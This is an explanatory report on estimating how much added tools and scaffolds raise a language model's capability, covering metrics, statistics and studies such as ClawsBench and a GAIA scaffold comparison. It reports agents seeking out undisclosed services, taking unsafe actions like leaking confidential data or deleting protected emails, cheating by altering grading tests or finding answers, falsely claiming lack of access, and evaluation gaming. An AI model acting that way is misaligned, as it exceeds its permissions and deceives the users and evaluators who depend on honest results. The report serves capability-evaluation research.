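# Estimating how much added tools raise an AI model's capability, and how dangerous the result could be

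## What tools add to a language model, and who needs to estimate it

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. By itself, it has no information from after its training, cannot act on anything outside the conversation, and is often unreliable at arithmetic. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) lists these limits as the reasons developers connected models to other programs.

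Those other programs are tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model uses the tool by writing out the function's name and inputs. A tool can be a calculator, a web browser, a debugger (a program for pausing other programs and looking inside them) or a code interpreter, which runs code the model writes. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to know what it could do with tools, and testing the model without them does not measure that.

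### One run, from question to answer

Suppose a user gives a model a file of 1,000 daily temperature readings from a weather station and asks for the average. Without tools, the model would have to add the readings one by one in text and would very likely make a mistake. With a code interpreter, the run might go as follows.

The software around the model sends it the question, the name of the file and a short description of the interpreter. The model returns a few lines of code. The software runs them, and the interpreter returns an error because ten rows hold the word "missing" where a number should be. The software adds the error message to the conversation and resends all of it, since a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. The model writes a second version that skips any row without a number, and this returns an average of 41.3 degrees Celsius. No place on Earth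 is that hot all year round, so the model writes code to list the largest values in the file. The list includes thirty readings of 999, the value this station's instrument records when its sensor fails. A third version leaves those out and returns 11.4 degrees, which the model reports to the user.

One of the two corrections in this run followed an interpreter error about the word "missing". The other depended on the model having some knowledge of weather, because the interpreter returned the wrong number, 41.3, without an error. A weaker model with the same interpreter might well have reported 41.3.

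The scaffold is the software around the model. It passes the user's request to the model, carries out any actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back so that the model can continue (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*). Many engineers call it a harness, which can be confused with an evaluation harness, the software that gives an agent test questions and grades its answers. The toolset is everything the scaffold lets the model call, which here is a single interpreter. An agent is the model, scaffold and toolset together.

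Scaffolds vary widely in size. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven systems, nearly all built for writing software. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of code that call one command-line tool in a loop. Claude Code, a commercial agent from the AI company Anthropic, gives its model 43 tools. The central loop is often a form of ReAct. In the evaluation group METR's (2026) summary, a ReAct agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. A test of an agent therefore tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

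### Three ways a tool can help

A tool can replace a skill that the model lacks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that take more than twenty steps to solve. The models solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles by reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% when they could hand the computation to an exact search program. The search program makes no mistakes, so the remaining failures came from models formatting their requests badly or copying out the answers wrongly. Smaller models made more of these errors.

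A tool can also let a model do something that would otherwise be impossible. Without tools, even a very capable model cannot look up today's weather, send an email or change the content of a website. Its score on such tasks without the tool must be zero, so the gain equals the score with the tool, and we learn little about the model by comparing the two scores.

A tool can also give feedback that lets the model fix its own errors, as the interpreter did with the weather file. This benefit is easy to confuse with that of having the tool do the computation, and *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) helps separate the two. Models had to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time, where finding each new term means computing with all the earlier ones. After a model had succeeded at one step by writing and running code, the researchers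 switched off execution, left the successful program in view, and gave the model the next step with up to three chances to revise. Two small models scored 0.4% or less, about what guessing would give, so rereading and revising did not help them when they couldn't run the code. With execution on and many terms to handle, the larger of the two often needed only one call, while the smaller needed several rounds of running and revising. The interpreter mostly replaced a skill for the larger model, while for the smaller one its feedback mattered too.

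*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that adding a code interpreter strictly enlarges the set of outputs a model has any chance of producing. The proof doesn't show how often the model will produce the useful ones. Tools have also helped little with some tasks. Wang and colleagues name translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, where the obvious tool would be another language model, quite possibly a weaker one.

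### Elicitation, and the gap it leaves

Whether a test shows any of these benefits depends on the tester. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes methods ranging from carefully written prompts to outside tools, used to avoid underestimating what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester measured and the score the same model could have reached with better elicitation.

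The gap can have mundane causes. In its guidelines for testing models, METR (2024) gives the example of agent code that formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off part of the task instructions. But the gap can also be large when there is no apparent bug of this kind. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that call for browsing and reading files, and the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

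Adding tools is one kind of post-training enhancement, a method that improves a finished model without training a new one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts these enhancements into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training.

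In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) doubt that "elicitation" always draws out an ability the model already had, as the word suggests. For example, a model that can add will also multiply if the prompt spells out how to build multiplication from addition, and it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or supplied one. They find the same difficulty with tools, where it is unclear how much the model itself contributes. The distinction may not matter much for judging danger, since the combined system can do the task either way, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the model will do with a different tool.

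### Reading the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, and the success rate is the share of attempts that pass. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 combinatorial problems. Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 61 of them (18.5%) without tools and 70.5% with a Python interpreter. That is a gain of 52 percentage points, which is different from a 52% improvement because the rate nearly quadrupled.

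A confidence interval is a range around a measured rate that accounts for chance variation in a limited sample. For 61 successes in 329 problems, the usual 95% interval is roughly 14% to 23%. Ranges computed this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

"Best of *k* attempts", or pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If a model solves a task half the time and its attempts are independent, its best-of-three rate on that task is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Requiring every attempt to succeed lowers the score instead. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. Two accurate reports on the same agent can therefore differ widely, and a reported gain from tools means little unless the report names the measure. An average also hides how successes are spread across tasks. A 50% success rate may come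 from a model that solves every task half the time, or from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Partly for this reason, the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* recommends reading the record of what an agent did alongside its pass rate.

### Who needs the estimate

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what customers will be able to do with it, and customers will try many more prompts and tools than the developer's own testers did. The developer also has to revisit the decision after release. The AI Security Institute includes new tools linked to a released model, such as web search, and new agent software from third parties among the reasons to test the model again.

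The problem is harder for someone who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download the weights, attach any tool and train the model further, and nobody can recall the copies. An estimate made at publication therefore has to hold for tools that do not exist yet. A developer who fears that someone will steal the weights faces much the same problem.

Outside evaluators worry that a developer could tweak a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of its underlying ability. METR argues that active elicitation makes this gaming harder, and gives that as one reason to test a model with enhancements rather than exactly as the developer supplies it.

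Regulators care about enhancements because they are cheap. Few organisations can afford the computing power to train a leading model, so those organisations are a natural target for rules. In Epoch AI's survey, though, the one-time cost of adopting an enhancement was always below 10% of the original training cost, and often below 0.1%. The survey is dated, since it covers only methods known by late 2023. Even so, a regulator who watches only the owners of large computing clusters will miss people who improve a model after its release.

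Finally, forecasters draw trend lines through scores. Starace points out that if different teams measured those scores with scaffolds of different quality, the line mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds. Forecasters also have to worry about a capability jump, a rise much larger than the earlier trend suggested. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated its own trend aggressively over the next six months and judged further development low-risk if the trend held, but it could not rule out a significant break from it.

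### Three questions that people run together

These users do not all want the same number. For example, a model might find twice as many faults in a set of practice programs once it has a debugger.

What does this tool add now? An experiment can settle that: same model, same practice programs, same budget, with the debugger and without.

Evaluators have to forecast what later tools will add to the same model, because they can't test a better debugger that doesn't exist yet. They usually leave room for error. METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to measured results to cover enhancements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if they have stolen the weights. Epoch AI's "safety buffer" is the same idea.

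The benchmark score is only a starting point for estimating how much harm could follow. The practice programs may not resemble software that people rely on. An attacker would also have to turn a fault into a working attack, and defenders with the same debugger may find and repair the fault first. A doubled score could raise the danger sharply if finding faults was the only thing holding attackers back, but it could leave the danger almost unchanged if some other step is the obstacle.

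Confusing these questions leads readers to overestimate or underestimate the danger. Those who assume that a large gain means a large danger have skipped the third question, and those who are reassured about next year by a low score today have skipped the second. Even careful people have little evidence for answering the second question. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists the effects of post-training enhancements among the things that researchers in capability evaluation do not yet understand.

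### Results that disagree

Published estimates of how much tools add to a language model vary widely. At the hardest setting of the formula test by Koplow and colleagues, one leading model of mid-2026 got 1 answer in 100 right without code execution, and 44 of the 46 that ran to completion with it. Another got 0 in 100 without it and 49 of 50 with it. Google's Project Naptime, which gave models a debugger and other tools for finding software flaws, is an earlier and better-known example of a large gain.

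*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to say what material a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. Before answering, it writes and runs a program that only reloads the photograph and displays it again. A model with no tools gets the answer right on its first try. Guo and colleagues tested two agents trained to use code on images, and found that 93% of the problems one agent solved with tools, and 96% of those the other solved with tools, could also be solved without them. This comparison slightly favors the no-tools side, because a problem counted as solvable without tools if either of two tool-free setups solved it. But one of the agents also scored higher on a test of high-resolution images when told not to use tools (78.5) than when using them (77.0).

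METR likewise found no measurable benefit when it replaced its simple scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tools can even reduce accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models' accuracy fell by an average of 24% when they were given tools for competition problems that counted as simple for them.

Differences between the benchmarks cannot explain all of this disagreement, because results also vary between models within a single study. Pati and colleagues gave every model the same 329 problems, the same interpreter and the same limit of eight rounds of tool calls. Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained 52 points, GPT-5.5 gained 14, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained less than 2, and GPT-OSS-120B solved ten fewer problems with the interpreter than without it.

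## Defining the gain to be measured

Pati and colleagues could credit those changes to the interpreter because they kept everything else the same. What they measured is a marginal gain: the change in success when an evaluator adds given tools to a stated baseline, meaning the setup without them. Let M be the model, B the baseline, T the added tools, D the set of tasks, K the budget and S the success rate. Then:

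gain = S(M, B + T, D, K) − S(M, B, D, K)

Claude 4.6 Sonnet's gain of 52 points is therefore specific to that model and to the interpreter, problems and limit on tool calls used in the test. Changing any of these can change the gain, because subtracting the baseline score does not cancel their effects.

### What each choice does to the answer

The gain from a scaffold may depend on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes a test of four models on banking conduct rules, each with five scaffolds. One Qwen model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it could reach the bank's policy only through a search tool, and 93.6% when the scaffold included a reviewer. The choice of scaffold made no detectable difference for one of the DeepSeek models. The evidence that scaffold effects vary between these models is only suggestive, because variation this large would turn up about 7 times in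 100 even if the scaffolds affected every model alike.

The measured gain also depends on the task set. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with or without a debugger, fails 40 either way, and solves the other 20 only with the debugger. The gain is 20 percentage points. Adding 100 tasks that the model fails either way reduces the gain to 10 points, although the model and the debugger haven't changed.

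The choice of budget can hide or create a difference between two setups. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for.) Under a tight enough token limit, the scaffold that uses more tokens would run out before finishing, and the pass rates could be far apart. A comparison at equal budget also needs to specify whether the budget is measured in time, tokens or money. Agents with more tools tend to take more steps, so two setups given equal time may not use the same number of tokens or cost the same.

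The choice of baseline probably causes most of the difficulty. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the software around it changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Six leading models tested with the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. An evaluator who adds a tool to the weaker scaffold starts 9.5 points lower, and some of the measured gain may come from fixing the scaffold's faults. Adding a search assistant to otherwise identical software raised scores by about 2 points, and this comparison is much closer to measuring a true marginal gain.

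The gain can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent built by the software company Vercel, whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the developers cut its tools from 15 to 2. Relative to the two-tool baseline, the other 13 tools had a marginal gain of −20 percentage points.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

Even with every choice fixed, two people can disagree about which of two gains is larger.

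| Change in success rate | Points | Ratio | Log-odds | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 8 | 5 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 40% |

If p is the success rate, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 10% success rate means odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are −3.89 at 2%, −2.20 at 10%, zero at 50% and 0.85 at 70%. The rise from 2% to 10% is therefore smaller than the rise from 50% to 70% in percentage points, but twice as large in log-odds.

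The best unit for the gain depends on what the user can do after a failure. An attacker who can check each attempt automatically and retry easily needs about 50 tries per success at a 2% success rate and about 10 at 10%, while going from 50% to 70% saves less than one try. The ratio of success rates is therefore the useful measure for this attacker. The gain in percentage points is more useful for someone who gets a single attempt, and the share of failures removed is more useful for a business that has to clean up after each mistake.

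Log-odds have a different attraction, which is that they fit a simple picture of ability and difficulty. Epoch AI uses this picture in its Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The formula is:

performance = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's problems range in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a success rate. Many tools do not act like a fixed addition to C, which would add the same log-odds on a given benchmark whatever the model's starting success rate. Adding one unit of log-odds, for example, would raise a success rate from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. A browser, by contrast, can raise a model's success rate on questions about today's weather from zero to nearly 100% without improving its arithmetic.

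Scores near either end of the range make gains hard to measure in any unit. In Epoch AI's data, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of a mathematics competition. No tool could have added more than 8 points on GSM8K, which is a ceiling effect. The competition problems could produce a floor effect, where a model improves a good deal but still solves almost nothing. Log-odds make small changes at both ends easier to see, but they also magnify differences due to chance. Going from one success in 100 to two adds 0.70 in log-odds, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04. If the starting score is zero, the gain in log-odds is infinite and the ratio is undefined.

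### Whether capability has a scale at all

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no unit measures capability itself, which makes it hard to choose one. To call one improvement twice as big as another, we need an interval scale, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. For test scores to provide such a scale, the score has to closely track what the test measures, and what the test measures has to closely track what we care about. Loose tracking is enough to rank people. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but the scores are nowhere near enough to conclude that the first person is 50% better.

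Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had made a similar point using FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point jump could mean that a model has become better at mathematics in general, or that it has picked up one skill that happens to let it solve 60 similar problems. This is a particular worry with tools, because they often supply a single skill.

Lewis thinks that more elaborate measures have the same weakness. The steps on Epoch AI's index look equal only because its formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data support little more than a ranking. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. By Lewis's figures, it was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional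 to time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lizka is more comfortable with time horizons because they estimate a real-world quantity. But METR (2026) concedes that its distribution of tasks is not very well defined, and that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

The replies to Lewis mostly accepted the argument but questioned how much trouble it causes. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another answered that temperature is less tidy than Lewis suggests, since two kinds of thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points but disagree in between. The second commenter said engineers cope by listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then testing models that connect the two. This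 commenter also recommended asking narrower questions, such as how likely a system is to help someone make a new virus. Lewis recommends something similar.

Tool gains can still be meaningful. Sonnet solved about 171 more of Pati and colleagues' problems with an interpreter than without one, and that is true whether or not capability has a scale. The argument does rule out claiming that the interpreter nearly quadrupled Sonnet's ability, or that a 52-point gain on one benchmark must be bigger than a 20-point gain on another. Some researchers convert gains into a common unit, the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect, but ten times the compute need not mean ten times the capability.

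### What "without tools" means

A debugger may add a great deal to a model that can only write text, but it may add almost nothing to a model with internet access and a shell (a command line for running other programs). A model with those tools can download a debugger or write a crude one.

Counting the available tools does not solve this, because one shell gives access to many others. Mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines, gives its model little besides a shell. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles figures in which Mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% on coding tasks with Claude Opus, against 77.6% for OpenHands, a much larger system. The comparison is loose, since the figures mix Opus 4 with Opus 4.5. Still, an evaluator who called the first setup "minimal tools" and the second "full tools" would find a gain of less than one point and could wrongly conclude that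 tools hardly matter.

Agents also look for tools that nobody has told them about. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell on a machine with several office services, but in some runs they did not describe those services to the agents. GPT-5.4 searched the machine for ways to reach the services in 80% of such runs with OpenAI's Codex as its scaffold, and in 4% with the OpenClaw scaffold. Some agents found the services this way and used them.

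A baseline is therefore better defined by what the agent can do, such as run code, install software or reach the network. The right baseline depends on whose use of the model is being assessed. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will almost certainly give it a shell, so a text-only baseline would overstate how much a debugger adds for them. The text-only baseline suits a chat service that runs no code.

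### ClawsBench, where the baseline misleads

Li and colleagues built working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, and wrote 44 tasks for them. Twenty are ordinary office work. The other 24 give the agent a chance to do harm, for instance by sending confidential figures to an outsider or deleting protected emails. The team tested six models and four scaffolds in 33 conditions, with five attempts at each task in each condition, and completed 7,224 runs.

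Every agent could reach the services through a terminal. What the researchers varied was written guidance: descriptions of each service's commands, and a prompt with ten general rules, such as processing every item and never leaking confidential information. Li and colleagues call this guidance "scaffolding", although it is text and the software around the model stayed the same. With OpenClaw, the results were:

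| Model | Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Unsafe actions with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 23% |

The low scores in the first column, including Claude Opus 4.6's, seem to reflect a lack of information rather than an inability to do office work. Li and colleagues call this an "information floor". Without guidance, between 39% and 65% of runs, depending on the model and scaffold, ended within three steps. In one of them, Flash-Lite made a single empty call and then replied that it had no access to the user's email, although it did. Other agents invented commands more than a thousand times in total. With full guidance, the share of runs that ended early fell to 7% or less.

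The size of the gain also depends heavily on the agent's starting score. GPT-5.4 reached similar final scores with OpenClaw and Codex, but it gained 52 points with OpenClaw (from 1% to 53%) and 29 with Codex (from 30% to 59%). Li and colleagues attribute the higher starting score to tool definitions built into Codex, which give the model some of the missing information. For Sonnet with OpenClaw, adding the command descriptions alone raised the success rate from 0% to 58%, but adding them to the ten rules lowered it from 58% to 56%.

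The safety results are misleading in the same way. Without guidance, agents using OpenClaw took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of the runs that tested for them. With full guidance, the rate was between 7% and 33% across all the scaffolds. Most of the unguided agents were harmless because they had not worked out how to do anything. An evaluator who tested only those agents would have reported a weak and safe system, even though a few pages of instructions would make it more capable and less safe.

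These gains are probably larger than the same guidance would produce elsewhere, because Li and colleagues refined it on the tasks they used for the test. They also designed the 24 safety tasks to provoke violations, so ordinary use could produce fewer. The sample of twenty ordinary tasks is small, and the 95% interval for Opus's 63% runs from 42% to 82%. Even with these caveats, the baseline is still flawed, because measuring what a tool adds requires giving the agents on both sides of the comparison a working description of whatever tools they have.

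### Revealed or created

The guidance in ClawsBench did no office work itself, so it seems to have revealed an ability the models already had. Other cases are harder to classify. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when models criticised and revised their own answers to reasoning and planning problems, they often did worse than if they had kept their first guess. They improved when an external program that never errs checked the answers. Criticism was unnecessary, because the model could guess many times and the checker could pick out a correct guess.

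Suppose each of a model's guesses at a problem has a 2% chance of being right. With 100 independent guesses and a perfect checker, the system succeeds about 87% of the time. The model produced every correct answer but could not tell which of its guesses were right, so it is unclear whether the checker revealed an ability to solve these problems or created one.

Whether adding a checker gives a model a new ability depends on what "capability" means, and Anwar and colleagues set out several possible definitions. Under one, a model has a capability over some range of inputs if its outputs match the desired ones across that range. By that definition, the model alone lacks the ability, and the model with the checker comes close to having it. Under another, a model has a capability if some part of its network can carry out the computation, even if that part is rarely active. The model might then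 have had the ability all along, but researchers would have to examine the network to find out, and they can do that only to a limited extent. Anwar and colleagues warn that people overestimate a model when they credit it with something that an elaborate prompt taught it on the spot.

Whether the tool supplies the crucial ability or brings out one the model already had, the whole system can do the task, but the difference affects what could prevent harm. If the tool supplies the ability, restricting access to it may work, and a weaker model with the same tool may be nearly as dangerous. If the model already had the ability, withholding one tool does little to prevent harm, because another tool or a better prompt may bring it out. Evaluators can get some evidence about which is true, without settling how to define the gain, by testing the tool with a weaker model and the model with a different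 tool.

### What an estimate must state

Vats and Golev want every comparison of coding agents to come with token use, delays and a full specification of the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues want researchers who compare models either to use one disclosed scaffold for all of them or to vary the scaffold deliberately and report the effect. An estimate of what tools add needs those details and some others:

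- The exact model version and its settings.
- The baseline: the scaffold, every tool in it, whether the agent could run code, install software or reach the network, and what instructions it had.
- The added tools, and anything else that changed along with them, such as a longer prompt.
- The tasks: how many, where they came from, and whether anyone adjusted the tools or prompts on those same tasks.
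- The budget in tokens, time, money and number of attempts, and how much of it each setup used.
- What counted as success, and whether the score is for one attempt or the best of several.
- Both success rates, so that readers can work out the gain in whatever unit they need, with the number of runs and a confidence interval.
- How the failures happened, including the share of runs in which the agent gave up early, refused, or never called the new tool.
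- Any harmful actions, counted separately for the baseline and for the agent with the added tools.

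## Running the comparison with and without tools

Once an evaluator has chosen the baseline, the added tools, the tasks and the budget, most of the remaining work is keeping everything else equal and finding out how much of the measured gain comes from chance or faulty software.

### Setting up the runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a debugger adds to an agent that already has a shell. The evaluator should first choose the tasks and set a few aside for trying out prompts and tool descriptions, because tuning these on the test tasks would inflate the gain. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to score a run and what to do with one that crashes. In Starace's scaffold study, the treatment of crashes changed the largest result by a factor of two.

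Both setups then get the same limits on tokens and time. The limits should be loose enough that neither setup would score much higher with more tokens or time. The evaluator can check this by plotting the success rate against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end, the limit was too low.

Only the debugger should differ between the two setups. This is hard to arrange because a new tool also adds a description to the prompt and may require a different version of the scaffold. An evaluator who adds a debugger, a browser and a search program together measures their combined effect, and needs further runs to separate the effect of each. If all the baseline runs happen one week and all the debugger runs the next, a change in the model provider's service will look like an effect of the debugger, so it is safer to alternate between the setups.

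Each setup should attempt each task several times, because the same model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next.

### How much chance contributes

The standard error measures how far a result typically falls from the true value by chance. For a success rate p on n tasks with one attempt each, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this formula to HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, and gets about 4 percentage points for a model that answers half of them correctly. With 86 tasks and the same success rate, it is 5.4 points.

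A gain is the difference between two such rates. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5.4² + 5.4²), or 7.6 points. The 95% interval extends about 15 points either way, so a debugger that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% would be hard to tell from one that had no effect.

This calculation ignores that both setups attempted the same tasks. Suppose the agent solves 43 of the 86 tasks without the debugger and 52 with it, a gain of 10.5 points. If the debugger lets the agent solve 12 new tasks but makes it fail 3 it solved before, only 15 tasks came out differently. The other 71 had the same result in both setups, so they add no noise to the comparison. Working from the difference on each task gives an interval of about 2 to 19 points, which excludes zero, while treating the two scores as unrelated gives −4 to 25.

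Pairing does not always help this much. If the model had solved 25 new tasks with the debugger but failed 16 it had solved without it, the net gain would still be 9 tasks, but the paired interval would be almost as wide as the unpaired one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) states that pairing reduces the error when the two setups tend to agree on which questions are easy and which are hard. To measure a gain to within 5 points either way, an evaluator needs about 770 tasks if the scores are independent and near 50%, but only about 300 if the setups get different results on one task in five.

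Repeated attempts also reduce the error, though by less than people often assume. Three attempts at each of 86 tasks produce 258 results, and if these were all independent, the standard error would be 3.1 points. But if the agent either always solved or always failed each task, the extra attempts would add no information and the standard error would still be 5.4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise in the model's answers. More attempts reduce only the noise in the answers.

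Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, standard errors that account for repeated attempts at the same question can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing, who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software were 40% to 60% too small.

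The usual remedy is to resample by task, a form of bootstrap. The evaluator draws 86 tasks at random from the set of 86, allowing repeats, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its attempts under both setups. The evaluator calculates the gain for this sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the gains. This accounts for both the pairing and the repeated attempts. In one of Starace's comparisons on 86 questions, each scaffold's score had an interval of 8 points either way. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of 11 points either way for the difference, while resampling by task gave 8.

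Testing many tools can also produce false positives, because on average one in twenty useless tools will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. An *evalci* re-analysis of a public comparison of several models found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Reading the failures

Even a sound statistical analysis cannot show that a tool was broken, so someone has to read the transcripts. The best place to start is the tasks where one setup did much worse than the other. When METR did this in its test of Claude Code and Codex, it found failures that an evaluator looking only at the totals would have blamed on the scaffolds. METR's scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

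Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Starace's account with Anthropic ran out of credit twice, and the company rejected 1,446 runs before they reached a model. Starace set these aside and ran them again. Other failures are harder to classify, such as when a content filter blocked the Claude models on two questions, one of which asked for a word from a pop song. A customer using the same service would meet the same filter, but someone running a model from downloaded weights would not, so how to count these runs depends on whose use the evaluator is assessing.

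Successful runs need checking too, because an agent may have cheated, for example by finding the answer file or altering the tests that grade its work. METR had a language model scan all its runs for cheating, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. This check is especially important when the added tool is a browser, because the answers to many benchmarks are public. An agent that looks them up will appear to have gained a lot from browsing.

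### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace's study, published in June 2026, follows much of this procedure but also shows how results can still mislead. It varied the scaffold and, partly by accident, the toolset. GAIA has 466 questions in three levels of difficulty. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 Level 2 questions, and publicly registered predictions before collecting data.

One scaffold was the simple ReAct loop. In another, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model planned the next steps, carried them out with tools, and then judged whether the answer needed more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then received the plan in a new prompt and carried it out.

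Five models attempted every question three times with each scaffold, with their optional extended reasoning switched off. The design called for 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 completed. These are the results for Level 2, where the "gap" is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap in points | Gap without runs hit by a software defect |
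|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and even three equally good scaffolds would show a gap by chance. Based on the intervals Starace gives for GPT-5.5, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points on average, so the observed 6 is weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. The interval around a gap calculated this way will nearly always exclude zero, though Starace treats GPT-5.5 as a borderline case on that basis. The intervals for the difference between each pair of scaffolds are more informative, and for GPT-5.5 all of them include zero.

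The larger gaps are too big to be chance, but one scaffold, ReAct, had different tools from the other two. Although Starace had planned to give all three the same set, ReAct kept the tools of the standard software package: a shell, Python and a browser that remembers which page it is on. The other two had a shell, Python, a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

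The other two scaffolds used the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the scaffold. Opus's scores with the two differed by 4 points or less, which could be chance. Nearly all of Opus's well-known gap therefore comes from the comparison in which the tools also changed, and some of it may come from having a search tool instead of a browser. Haiku did 20 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini did 11 points worse. So the scaffold itself can matter a good deal, and which one works better can depend on the model.

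### The defect that halved a gap

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its published software did not recognise. The scaffold sent the faulty record back with its next request, which the service rejected, ending the run. This happened in 314 runs, all with Claude models using the two scaffolds that had the search tool. Starace patched the software for the last round of attempts, but most of the losses still occurred in that round.

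If these runs count as failures, Opus scores 70% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 14 points. Excluding them raises the Planner-Actor-Rater score to 84% and the gap to 28 points. Starace regards the larger gap as the corrected one, since the defect had nothing to do with the scaffold's quality.

The true gap is uncertain, however, because nobody knows how the lost runs would have ended. Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater. The gap would be 14 points if Opus had failed all of them and 31 if it had solved all of them. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. They may well have been harder, since the error tended to occur after the scaffold had dropped earlier web addresses from a long conversation. If Opus had solved them at its ReAct rate of 56%, the gap would be 23 points.

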